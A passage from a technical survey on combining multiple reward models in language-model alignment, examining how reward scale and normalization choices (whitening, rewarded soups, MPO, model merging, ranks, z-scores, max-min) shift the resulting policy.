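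Unequal nominal weights are a different matter. RDPO has none, but a developer who wanted an 80/20 split might apply it to the whitened components. Each component is a mixture of both rewards, so the weights on the original rewards become Σ^(−1/2) times the nominal weights:

| Correlation between the rewards | Weight on first reward | Weight on second reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
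| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| +0.3 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| +0.5 | 0.83 | −0.02 |
| +0.7 | 0.93 | −0.16 |

At a correlation of 0.7, if two responses are equal on the first reward, training favors the one that does worse on the second. The second reward may still rise during training because it is correlated with the first. Applying the weights before whitening doesn't work either. If the rewards are uncorrelated, whitening rescales each weighted reward to a variance of 1, which cancels the weights. A developer who wants to keep an 80/20 split between the original rewards would have to skip whitening.

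With three or more rewards, whitening reduces the extra influence of overlapping rewards. In the dean example, the squared correlation with the total falls from 0.66 to 0.57 for teaching and for administration, and rises from 0.23 to 0.33 for publications. That is sensible if teaching and administration scores partly measure the same thing. But if the three rewards belong to three people, two of whom usually agree, whitening gives each of those two only 0.77 times the third person's weight. Agreement between people isn't double counting, and a developer who promised all three equal weight would break that promise by whitening.

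Whitening also amplifies the little that people who mostly disagree have in common. If Ana's and Ben's normalized scores have a correlation of −0.9, their sum is small for most responses, and whitening multiplies it by about 3.2. The policy then moves much further in response to what they agree about, even if that is mostly noise in the two reward models.

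## Where the scale enters when separately trained models are mixed

The methods so far all add scores together, either during training or when choosing among candidates. A developer can instead train one language model, called an expert, on each reward and mix the finished models. This avoids adding scores, but differences in scale between the rewards still affect the mix. An expert trained on widely spread scores often ends up further from the reference policy, and it then has more influence on the mix.

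### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues call their version of this method a rewarded soup. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each reward.
2. Average the copies' parameters (the numbers inside the neural network) with coefficients λ1, ..., λK that add to one. Try many sets of coefficients and keep the one that maximizes the user's own reward on validation examples.
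3. Use the averaged model, which costs no more to run than a single expert.

Training on summed rewards requires a new run for every weighting, while a soup needs only K runs because changing λ takes no training.

The method rests on two hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. If two experts score 2 and 6 on factuality, the model made by averaging them equally should score at least 4. Networks trained from scratch don't have this property, but the shared starting model keeps the experts close enough together for it to hold. The second is that varying λ traces out the whole Pareto front.

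Rame and colleagues compared soups with models trained on weighted sums of the same two rewards. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. The soups' area was 0.367 against 0.340 for summed rewards on news summaries, 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit summaries, and 0.140 for both on image captions. Changing a reward's units multiplies both areas by the same factor, so a scale mismatch doesn't affect this comparison. But the areas can't show where on the front a 50/50 soup lands.

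With two similar aesthetic rewards for an image generator, the soups beat the models trained on summed rewards. But when the researchers added an opposing reward, a safety detector whose scores fell as image quality rose, training on the summed rewards did better.

A separate test on captions used two rewards, BLEU1 and ROUGE, which both count the words that a caption shares with human-written ones. Setting λ equal to the user's weight came close to the best result any λ could give. However, the captioning plots rescale each reward so that the starting model scores 1 and the worst model scores 0. If the user's weights apply to these rescaled rewards, the test shows that λ matches the weights when the rewards are on a common scale, but not that it would match weights on raw scores.

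### The formula for mixed policies

Mixing the policies themselves is easier to analyse than averaging parameters. A weighted geometric mean takes each expert's probability for a response, raises it to the power λ_k, multiplies the results together and rescales them so that they add to one over all responses. Suppose that expert k has reached the exact solution for its reward r_k and its own KL coefficient β_k, which is proportional to reference × exp(r_k/β_k). In the product, the powers of the reference policy add up to one, which leaves

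mix(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × exp( λ1·r1(x, y)/β1 + ... + λK·rK(x, y)/βK ).

If all the experts share one β, the mixed policy is exactly the one that training on the raw weighted sum would give, with λ as the nominal weights. The effective weight of expert k is λ_k·σ_k/β_k, so with equal β and spreads of 4 and 1, a half-and-half mix gives the first reward 80% of the influence and the second 20%.

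The formula also shows how to correct the mismatch. The developer can train the wide reward's expert with a β four times as large, z-score both rewards before training the experts, or set λ to 1/5 and 4/5. These corrections work even without access to the reward models. The logarithm of expert_k / reference equals r_k/β_k plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so its spread over responses sampled from the reference policy is σ_k/β_k.

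The KL divergence between an expert and the reference policy also measures the expert's strength. For normally distributed scores it is (σ_k/β_k)²/2, which is 8 for the expert with a spread of 4 and 0.5 for the one with a spread of 1. If the developer chose each β so that both experts had the same KL divergence, their effective weights would match their nominal weights.

*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) applies geometric mixing to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, an expert's output is a normal distribution. The weighted geometric mean of normal distributions is also normal, so the mix can be computed exactly. The paper uses the same KL coefficient, 0.1, for all experts.

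Their two rewards are ImageReward, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, and VILA, which measures aesthetic quality. They replace each VILA score r with 4r − 2 to give the two rewards similar ranges. The −2 cancels, but if the aesthetic expert trains on the rescaled scores, multiplying by 4 makes that expert's effective weight four times as large. The table shows average scores for mixed policies and for soups of the same experts. The untrained model scores 0.22 on ImageReward and −0.15 on rescaled VILA.

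| Weight on ImageReward | Mixed policies: ImageReward | Mixed policies: VILA | Soup: ImageReward | Soup: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.65 | −0.12 |

At equal weights, the mixed policies gained 0.39 on ImageReward and 0.41 on VILA. The similarity of these gains depends on the choice to multiply VILA scores by 4, since the VILA gain is only about 0.10 in its original units. The soups gained less than half as much on each reward, but they took 5.1 seconds per image, compared with 10.1 for mixing policies, which requires running both experts.

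The exact solution contains another implicit weight, because the mean of the mixed distribution weights each expert by λ_k divided by the variance of its output at that step. If two experts have equal λ and one has half the other's variance, it gets two-thirds of the weight. The two experts in this experiment had different variances.

### Does the formula hold for averaged parameters?

Rame and colleagues prove that averaging parameters gives roughly the same predictions as averaging the experts' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts. For small changes, averaged outputs and geometrically mixed policies are nearly the same, so a soup's effective weights are also about λ_k·σ_k/β_k. The approximation is worst for an expert that has moved far from the starting model, typically one with a widely spread reward or a small β. In the image experiment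 above, the soups fell so far short of the mixed policies that the approximation probably doesn't hold there.

Rame and colleagues also analyse a simplified case without a KL penalty. Each reward has a single best point in parameter space, its expert reaches that point, and the reward falls with the squared distance from it. Multiplying a reward by ten makes it fall ten times as steeply but does not move the best point, so the expert and any soup made from it stay the same.

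In this case the reward's scale matters only when the user states her weights. Let Δ_k be the gap between what reward k's own expert scores on it and what the other expert scores. A step in their proof gives the best coefficient for a user with weights μ1 and μ2:

λ1 = μ1·Δ1 / (μ1·Δ1 + μ2·Δ2).

If the gaps are 4 and 1, a user who wants to weight the raw scores equally should set λ to 0.8 for the reward with the larger gap and 0.2 for the other. With λ at one half, each reward loses a quarter of its gap, and the soup is best for a user who divides each reward by its gap before weighting them equally. This works like min-max normalization with endpoints taken from trained policies, although nobody chose it as a normalization.

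With equal gaps, the half-and-half soup keeps 75% of the gap on each reward. The best possible model may keep more, depending on how differently the two rewards respond to the same parameter changes. If neither reward falls off more than twice as fast as the other in any direction, the best model keeps at most 78% on average. If one can fall off up to ten times as fast as the other, the best model may keep up to 92%.

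The captioning results fit this picture only partly. As λ changed, ROUGE changed quadratically, as the analysis assumes, but BLEU1 changed linearly.

In a 50/50 soup, the reward with the wider spread can have 80% of the influence, or the spreads can have no effect, depending on how the developer trained the experts. With a KL penalty, doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight β, and the expert moves further from the reference policy. Without the penalty, GRPO cancels the scale of a single reward when it divides by the group's spread. Common optimizers such as Adam have a similar effect, because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients.

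Rame and colleagues' summarizing models had a KL penalty, and the two reward models came from separate projects, so the spreads of their scores may well have differed. For the image generator, however, the researchers normalized the rewards before training the experts. They kept the better-scoring half of 10,000 generated images and rescaled each reward so that the lowest score in that half was 0 and the average was 1.

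### MPO and its normalization operator

Some methods mix experts trained without a reward model. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) trains each expert with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on annotators' pairwise choices. DPO uses β·ln(expert / reference) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the annotators' log-odds still set the scale of the expert's log-ratios. Ben's choices are noisier than Ana's, so his expert's log-ratios are half as large, and an equal mix of the two experts gives Ana twice Ben's effective weight.

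The paper's main theorem is that the policy that maximizes the lowest of the rewards is a weighted geometric mean of the experts, provided they share the same reference policy and β. The next sections cover this max-min rule in general. The best λ minimizes the average logarithm of the normalizing constant, the sum by which the mixed probabilities must be divided. The method finds it by sampling 40 responses from the reference policy at each step and adjusting λ, without further training of the experts.

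Wang and colleagues first apply a normalization operator to each reward:

P(r(x, y)) = r(x, y) − β · ln( average of exp(r(x, y′)/β) over the reference policy's responses y′ ).

The operator subtracts the same term from every response to a prompt, so it removes offsets but leaves spreads unchanged, although the paper describes it as putting the rewards on a shared scale. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β = 1. Scores of 2 and 0 become 0.57 and −1.43, and scores of 20 and 0 become 0.69 and −19.31. The gaps are still 2 and 20. The paper's proof shows only that one reward's normalized scores can't all lie above, or all below, another's.

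If the developer fixes λ in advance, the operator doesn't affect the result, because a constant for each prompt cancels in a weighted sum. The paper's result for this case is the geometric mean of the experts, so an 80/20 mismatch in the experts stays 80/20.

The operator does matter when the method chooses λ to protect the reward that is doing worst. Without it, a reward model whose scores are always lower than the others' would always count as the worst-served, and the policy would follow that model alone. The operator makes the best value any policy can reach on each reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, exactly 0, so the worst-served reward is the one that falls furthest short of its own best.

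That shortfall equals β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reward's expert, so MPO minimizes the policy's largest divergence from any expert. This doesn't correct for spread. If two rewards have jointly normal scores under the reference policy, the formula for λ gives each a weight of one half whatever their spreads, so spreads of 4 and 1 again produce an 80/20 split.

With three rewards, MPO can make the mismatch worse. For example, if the rewards are uncorrelated and normally distributed with spreads of 4, 4 and 1, equal coefficients would give the narrow reward 11% of the influence. MPO's coefficients are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, which give it 1.4%. This happens because the narrow reward's expert is close to the reference policy, so a compromise between the other two experts is already almost as close to that expert as to them. If Ben's expert is close to the reference policy only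 because his choices were noisy, MPO still treats him as nearly satisfied.

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write film reviews, with one expert for positive sentiment and one for brevity. The method gave the sentiment expert a coefficient of 0.386. This mix beat six other coefficients between 0 and 1 on the max-min objective, which shows that the search for λ worked, but not that readers would find the two goals evenly balanced.

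The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and three experts. The researchers compared MPO with a soup that had equal coefficients and with a model trained by reinforcement learning on the max-min objective, using z-scored rewards. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the reference model's. These are the win rates, leaving out ties:

| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
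|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Soup | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% |
| 0.1 | Max-min training | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | Soup | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | Max-min training | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% |

MPO had the highest minimum at both settings. But at β = 0.1, its answers lost to the reference model's on helpfulness, and its average win rate was lower than the soup's (51.2% against 53.5%). At β = 0.5, it did better than the soup on two of the three objectives. The methods differ in how they mix or train as well as in how they choose weights, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization operator.

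At β = 0.1 the method also gave the humour expert a coefficient close to zero. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmlessness expert already scored well on the humour reward model. But the GPT judges preferred the harmlessness expert's humour to the reference model's in only 46.3% of comparisons. The choice of λ had left the humour expert with almost no influence, although the developer had never given humour a low priority.

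### Expert strength in model merging

Researchers have met the same problem when merging models trained on different skills, where no reward scales are involved. They describe each model by its task vector, the difference between its parameters and the starting model's, and measure its strength by the vector's length (its norm). If two perpendicular task vectors have lengths 4 and 1, their average points almost the same way as the longer one, with a cosine of 0.97 to the longer and 0.24 to the shorter.

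*DisTaC* (2025) reports that adding a single expert with a long task vector degraded every merging method tested, by up to 14%. It also proves that the short vector's contribution vanishes as the gap in length grows, and proposes conditioning the vectors before merging by distillation (training one model to imitate another).

A simpler remedy is to make the vectors equally long. *Task Alignment* (2026), which merges vision models, tests a baseline called NormAvg that shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest before averaging them. Every method in the study did best on the pair of tasks whose vectors were the shortest and most similar in length.

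For small changes, shrinking an expert's task vector to a quarter of its length is roughly equivalent to quadrupling β. If length were proportional to σ/β, NormAvg would therefore bring the earlier 80/20 mix close to an even split. However, two updates of the same length can change a model's answers by very different amounts. NormAvg also scales every task vector to the length of the shortest, so if one person's expert has barely moved from the starting model, the merged model will hardly differ from the starting model for anyone.

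KL divergence measures the change in answers directly. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) uses it to compare experts trained by reinforcement learning in different domains, and finds that merging gives extra gains only when their policies are close. For instance, a coding expert was fairly close to the multi-domain model on mathematics problems, so it was a natural candidate to merge with the mathematics expert.

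Training length also affects an expert's strength. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) fine-tuned vision models for 256 or 2,048 steps. Longer training raised the experts' average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but with three common merging methods, the models merged from 256-step experts were about 3% more accurate than those merged from 2,048-step experts. The results for language models were similar. Rame and colleagues doubled their training steps and still obtained good fronts, so a moderate increase may be harmless. But a developer who trains each expert until it stops improving may train some for much longer than others, which gives those experts extra weight.

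According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the updates of experts trained by reinforcement learning are sparse and fall on different parameters. If only one of three experts changes a parameter, equal averaging keeps a third of that change. The paper's method separates the parameters that several experts changed from those that only one did, and rescales the changes to preserve each expert's specialized behaviour. The researchers tested it mainly on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Restoring the full change makes sense when the experts have different skills, since the merged model should be good at all of them. But if the experts represent three people who disagree, equal weighting is meant to keep only a third of each person's change.

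Other developers leave the mismatch in place and tune the coefficients. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt to build one model for instruction following, function calling and general requests, using three rewards with quite different structures. Training on all three at once made the model worse at following strict instructions, so the developers trained three GRPO experts and merged them in two stages. They used a grid search over the merged models to choose separate coefficients for different groups of parameters. The search can compensate for differences in expert strength because the developers can test each merged model on the skills they want. For experts that represent people, a grid search would first need a way to score how well a merged model serves Ana and Ben together, which again requires a common scale.

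## How far the choice changes the resulting policy

A small example shows that the choice of rule alone can decide the outcome. Two reward models, A and B, score six responses to one prompt, and the developer weights the models equally. The table gives each response's total under a raw sum, min-max, z-scores and ranks. Each model's ranks run from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), and tied responses share their average rank.

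| Response | Model A | Model B | Raw sum | Min-max | Z-score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 7 |
| 2 | 95 | 1 | 96 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 8 |
| 4 | 42 | 1.1 | 43.1 | 0.97 | −0.17 | 9 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 | 42 | 0.91 | −0.37 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.56 | 4 |

Response 1 wins under the raw sum, response 2 under min-max, response 3 under z-scores and response 4 under ranks.

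For every rule except ranks, the winner depends only on the exchange rate, which is the number of points on A that count as much as one point on B. The rate is 1 for the raw sum. For min-max it is the ratio of the two ranges, 100/2 = 50, and for z-scores it is the ratio of the standard deviations, 34.7/0.58, or about 60. Response 2 scores 5 points lower than response 1 on A and 1 point higher on B, and response 3 scores 55 points lower than response 2 on A and 1 point higher on B. So response 1 wins at any rate below 5, response 2 between 5 and 55, and response 3 above 55. Min-max and z-scores imply similar rates, but they pick different responses because the rates happen to fall on either side of 55.

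Nobody would choose a seventh response that scores −100 on A and 1 on B, but adding it doubles the range of A's scores, which raises the min-max rate to 100. Response 3 now wins under min-max, by 1.70 to 1.475. The winners under the other three rules stay the same.

Response 4 can't win at any exchange rate between A and B. A policy that gives response 2 nine times out of ten and response 3 otherwise averages 1.1 on B, the same as response 4, and 89.5 on A instead of 42. Response 4 wins on ranks because narrowly beating scores of 40 and 41 on A counts as much as response 2 beating 42 and 41 with a score of 95. Its win also depends on responses 5 and 6, which are no better than response 2 on B and much worse on A. Without them, the other four responses tie on ranks.

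A trained policy spreads its probability over many responses, so it changes less abruptly than the winner in the table. In the exact solution with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives every response the same probability, min-max with six responses gives response 2 a probability of 49% and response 3 a probability of 38%. Adding the seventh response changes these to 21% and 63%.

### Constants that only relabel the weights

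Some of these differences disappear if the developer is free to choose the weights. Suppose a rule divides each reward r_k by a constant c_k that is the same for every prompt. The weighted sum is then

w1·r1/c1 + ... + wK·rK/cK = S · (v1·r1 + ... + vK·rK),

where S = w1/c1 + ... + wK/cK and v_k = (w_k/c_k)/S. The new weights v_k also add to one. Since the exact solution divides the sum by β, the normalized rewards give the same policy as the raw rewards with weights v_k and a KL coefficient of β/S.

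In the earlier example, helpfulness had a standard deviation of 5 and brevity a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by these and weighting the results equally gives S = 0.6. This produces the same policy as using raw scores with weights of 1/6 for helpfulness and 5/6 for brevity, and a KL coefficient 1.67 times as large.

A developer who trains a policy at every possible weighting, and rescales β to match, therefore reaches the same set of policies with or without the constants. This holds for min-max scaling with endpoints from a fixed dataset and, as long as no score reaches the clipping limit, for the frozen z-scores of Xu and colleagues. If the developer does not rescale β, the two sets differ somewhat, because S depends on the weights. In the example, S ranges from 0.2, with all the weight on helpfulness, to 1, with all the weight on brevity.

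A poor choice of scaling constants makes the sweep over weights uneven. Suppose the raw helpfulness scores have a spread of 5 and the raw brevity scores have a spread of 1. A developer who combines these raw scores, trying brevity weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, gets eight policies that favor helpfulness and one that favors brevity. She can fix this by adding more settings near 0.9. But if she has decided to train only one policy, at 50/50, the constants determine which policy she gets.

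### A study that found almost no difference

One recent experiment seems to show that the rule hardly matters. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to follow weights written into its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, a second component, the adversary, shifts the sampling towards the weights that the model currently performs worst on.

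The adversary uses a soft rank to compare objectives with different scales. For each response in a batch of eight, it averages sigmoid(τ · (difference in reward)) over the other seven responses. This average becomes the response's rank in the batch when τ is very large, and is close to a rescaled raw score when τ is small.

Lee and colleagues replaced this soft rank with min-max normalization and averaged the results over five seeds. The Pareto fronts for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness were close to those from the soft rank. They also tried τ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 on three pairs of objectives. The four fronts were close for harmlessness and helpfulness, and no setting was consistently better for the other two pairs. They conclude that the soft rank isn't responsible for their method's success, and that its advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know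 each reward's range.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the adversary uses normalized scores and the policy trains on the raw weighted sum throughout. Replacing the soft rank with min-max changes how often the policy trains on each weighting, but a 50/50 weighting still adds half of one raw score to half of the other.

How the weights were sampled did matter in some cases. Lee and colleagues replaced the adversary with three fixed distributions. The one concentrated near 50/50 weights was the best of the three when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and the worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

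### The size of the effect at one weighting

At a fixed weighting, the measured effect of this choice varies widely. In *Two is better than one*, normalizing before summing instead of after changed accuracy by 20 points, while the coding models of Hu and colleagues mostly differed by 0.2 points or less. Differences in how strongly the rewards conflict explain part of this variation.

Some methods use the weighted sum only to decide which of two responses the policy should prefer. Lee and colleagues point out that, without a common scale, the reward that varies most decides the label. The share of pairs whose label flips when the developer normalizes the rewards is therefore one measure of the effect. For two normally distributed rewards with spreads of 5 and 1, equal weights and a correlation of ρ, the raw total and the z-scored total have a correlation of

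c = 6(1 + ρ) / √((26 + 10ρ)(2 + 2ρ)),

and the share of flipped pairs is arccos(c) divided by 180°. Lee and colleagues measured rank correlations between pairs of real reward models, on answers from the language model before reward training. The table shows how many labels would flip at those correlations if the spreads were 5 and 1. The top two rows are hypothetical pairs for comparison.

| Pair of rewards | Correlation | Labels that flip |
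|---|---|---|
| Rewards that mostly agree | +0.65 | 9% |
| Unrelated rewards | 0 | 19% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | −0.19 | 22% |
| Humour and helpfulness | −0.43 | 26% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | −0.65 | 31% |

Flipped labels change the final policy only if different weights lead to different policies. When Lee and colleagues paired the faithfulness reward with a different summary reward model, their method gave almost identical summaries at every weighting. The results varied only slightly even when they trained a separate model for each weighting, so rescaling the rewards could hardly have changed them.

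The choice of scale changes the policy more when the policies trained on each reward alone behave very differently. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. At 50/50, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Dividing the rewards by different constants would move the 50/50 answer to a different point between the list and the refusal.

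A developer can therefore get a rough limit on the effect by training at the extreme weights first. Subramanian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *PackFlow*, provide an example from chemistry. Their model proposes structures for molecular crystals, and they trained it on two rewards, one for low energy and one for weak forces on the atoms. They z-scored each reward within a group and mixed the results at three weightings:

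| Model | Structures with overlapping atoms | Distance from the real crystal | Density error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.53% | 0.286 | 4.69% |
| All weight on forces | 1.53% | 0.284 | 5.91% |
| Equal weights | 1.62% | 0.278 | 5.39% |
| All weight on energy | 1.71% | 0.277 | 5.21% |

Going from one extreme weighting to the other changed the share of structures with overlapping atoms by 0.18 points, while training lowered it by 0.8 to 1.0 points. If results at intermediate weights lie between those at the extremes, no rescaling of the two rewards would have mattered much for this measure. Rescaling could have mattered more for density, where the extremes differ by 0.7 points and every trained model did worse than the untrained one.

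### Rules that change the objective

The argument about relabelled weights fails when the divisor changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose A's scores spread ten times as widely as B's on one prompt and equally widely on another. After z-scoring within each prompt, one point of B counts as much as 10 points of A on the first prompt, but only as much as one point of A on the second.

On the first prompt, one response scores 5 points higher on A and 1 point lower on B than the alternative. If one point on B is worth 10 points on A, the policy should choose the alternative. On the second prompt, one response scores 1.5 points higher on A and 1 point lower on B than the alternative. If one point on B is worth one point on A, the policy should choose that response. No fixed weighting of the raw scores produces both choices, because one point on B would have to be worth more than 5 points on A and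 also less than 1.5.

Reversing both choices would raise the total on A by 3.5 points without changing the total on B, so the policy that per-prompt normalization favors is not on the Pareto front of average raw scores. This is a real loss if A's scores spread so widely on the first prompt because more is at stake there, but perhaps not if the annotators were just more consistent on that prompt.

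*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the new objective exactly for a single pass-or-fail reward. If a response passes with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO divides the gradient of p by this, which gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Over many prompts, GRPO maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average pass rate, although the effect is weaker when the groups are small.

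The transformation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 11% on one prompt increases the transformed value by 0.48, while raising it from 50% to 70% on another increases it by 0.41. GRPO therefore gives more weight to the first improvement, even though it adds half as many correct answers. *GDPO* divides each reward by its own standard deviation for each prompt, so the same arithmetic should apply to every pass-or-fail check in the sum. A weight of one half then applies to the transformed pass rate rather than the reported one.

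The change can also depend on the number of responses per prompt. In the diversity experiment in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, dividing by the group's spread lowered the predicted probability of the best answer by 0.19 with four responses and by 0.08 with eight, but made almost no difference at another group size. The researchers found no formula for this pattern and computed it numerically. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, the division made little difference with two responses and gave slightly worse results with four.

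Dividing rewards by a small spread also magnifies noise in the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when the rewards were dense and noisy, as scores from preference models usually are. On mathematics problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards, the division made almost no difference. Results from tasks with checkable answers may therefore understate how much the choice matters for reward models of people's preferences.

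### Normalization changes the overall training pressure

Normalization also changes how strongly the combined reward pulls the policy away from the reference policy. In the helpfulness and brevity example, the scores have standard deviations of 5 and 1, weights of 0.5 each and no correlation. The raw weighted sum has a standard deviation of 2.55, and the weighted sum of z-scores has one of 0.71. If the scores are normally distributed and β = 1, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is 3.25 for the raw sum and 0.25 for the z-scores. If the policy trained on normalized rewards behaves better, that may be because it moved less and exploited fewer errors in the reward models. To separate this effect from the change in balance between the rewards, the developer could lower β to about 0.28 for the z-scored rewards, which gives both policies the same KL divergence.

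Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that this pressure matters. If the sampling favors no objective, a policy that ignores the weights in its prompt receives each of M rewards at an average weight of 1/M, while an expert trained on one reward receives it at full weight. Lee and colleagues prove that dividing β by M restores each reward's pull to what the expert receives. The fronts improved when they cut β from 0.2 to 0.1 for two objectives and to 0.067 for three. They had also raised the limit on how far the policy could move, which may explain part of the gain. A change in pressure can shift the front itself, whereas relabelling the weights only moves the policy along a front.

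GRPO without a KL penalty removes most of this effect, because dividing the total by the group's spread cancels the total's scale. Replacing z-scores with ranks brings the effect back. In *HumorGen*, the rank-based advantages had a standard deviation of 0.60, compared with 1 for z-scores, which made the updates smaller. Choi and colleagues used a wider range of rank values, which made the updates larger.

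At step 175, the rank-trained model matched GRPO's final validation reward, and its answers won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model's. This near-tie suggests that training on ranks mostly made learning faster.

Comparisons between normalized and raw rewards often change both the balance among the rewards and the overall optimization pressure, so their effects are hard to separate. In the Swiss-Knife ablation, for example, turning off normalization also made the tournament term far larger than all the scorers combined.

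### Two tests of a single normalizing term

The cleanest tests keep the training recipe fixed and change only how the developer scales one reward. Two such tests from 2026 gave very different results.

*FLOORA* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for architectural design, combining a reward model's unbounded score with three checks scored between 0 and 1. Without normalization, the reward model's score climbed to 28.7 while the checks ended at 0.38, 0.76 and 0.00, averaged over three seeds. With normalization, the checks reached high scores at every setting of the scaling constant from 1 to 4, so normalization was essential but its exact amount hardly mattered.

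Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, found the opposite. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs that choose a set of items under strict constraints. Each item has a value, and some pairs add or subtract value when the program selects both. The reward gives a weight of 0.1 to format, 0.2 to code that runs and respects the constraints, and 0.7 to the value of the chosen set. A solution that breaks any constraint gets 0 for the value part.

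The researchers scaled the third part from 0 to 1 by dividing its value by an estimate of the highest possible value. The estimate has one term for single items and one for pairs. The original pair term multiplied the average positive pair value by the number of pairs that could fit. For the ablation, they replaced this term with the sum of the largest positive pair values that could fit and changed nothing else.

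Suppose a problem has ten positive pairs worth 1 to 10, and only three pairs can fit. The original term is 5.5 × 3 = 16.5, and the new one is 10 + 9 + 8 = 27. Ignoring the single items, a solution worth 15 would score 0.91 under the original rule and 0.56 under the new one. The new estimate is never lower than the original, and the two terms are equal when every positive pair fits. The change can therefore only lower the reward for a good solution, which also shrinks the lead of a solution that respects the constraints over one that breaks them. GRPO's division by the group's spread can't restore that lead relative to the other two parts of the reward.

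The share of problems for which the model's program returned a valid solution fell from 97.8% to 70.4%, averaged over three seeds. Most failures broke a constraint, as the smaller lead would suggest. The individual runs scored 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so the new term seems to have made training more likely to go wrong, rather than making every run slightly worse. Three runs are too few to estimate how likely. Massoudi and colleagues describe their recipe as strongly sensitive to the random seed once this term changes. They also found large differences between seeds when they removed other parts of the recipe, which suggests that it is fragile.

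Both tests used hand-built checks for most of the reward, and neither compared different families of rules. No published study appears to have compared min-max, z-scores and ranks on the same reward models, let alone on models of individual people. Bai and colleagues came closest by comparing a raw sum, z-scores and a quantile rule on the same rewards, but they left out min-max. A direct comparison would need trained policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy, and enough seeds to average out swings like those in the solver experiment. For two people's reward models, the only estimates of how much the rule matters come from calculations like the one for flipped labels, in which it matters most when the two people disagree.

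## Combining rules other than the weighted sum, and what each needs from a common scale

A weighted sum adds one reward's points to another's, so the exchange rate between them decides the outcome. Developers can combine rewards in other ways, and some of these ignore the constants that reward models leave arbitrary. Suppose someone multiplies all of Ben's scores by 10, or adds 10 to each of them. Ben's ranking of the responses stays the same, but the combined choice may change:

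| Rule | What it maximizes | Multiplying Ben's scores | Adding a constant to Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w1·r1 + ... + wK·rK | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Max-min | The lowest of r1, ..., rK | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Nash welfare | The product of the gains r_k − zero_k | No effect | No effect if his zero moves too, otherwise can change the choice |
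| Voting rules | For example, the sum of ranks | No effect | No effect |
| Log-sigmoid sum | The sum of ln sigmoid(r_k − reference_k) | Can change the choice | No effect if his reference level moves too |

Different rules can choose different policies from the same two reward models. For example, Ana's model scores response a 2 points above b, and Ben's scores b 1 point above a. With no KL penalty, a policy that picks a with probability p gives Ana a gain of 2p and Ben a gain of 1 − p, each measured from that person's worse response. The sum of the gains is 1 + p, so maximizing it means picking a every time. Max-min equalizes the gains at p = 1/3, which favors Ben. Nash welfare maximizes their product, 2p(1 − p), by picking each response half the time.

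If Ben's gap is small only because he chose carelessly, the even split is right. His narrow scale makes his gains look small, so the sum gives him too little influence, and max-min, which helps whoever has gained least, gives him too much.

### Max-min and the reward that never counts

Max-min is meant to protect whoever is doing worst, but an offset between reward models can defeat it. Suppose reward model A scores every response between 0 and 1, and reward model B scores every response between 5 and 6. A's score is always lower, so B has no influence. If response x scores 0.9 on A and 5.2 on B, and response y scores 0.8 on A and 6.0 on B, max-min picks x, although y is far better on B and only slightly worse on A. A developer who added B to protect a second group of users would in effect be training on A alone.

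Subtracting each model's lowest possible score fixes this case. Response x now gets 0.9 from A and 0.2 from B, while y gets 0.8 and 1.0, so y has the higher minimum and wins. But the scale still matters. If B's range were ten times as wide, x would get 0.9 and 2, y would get 0.8 and 10, and x would win again.

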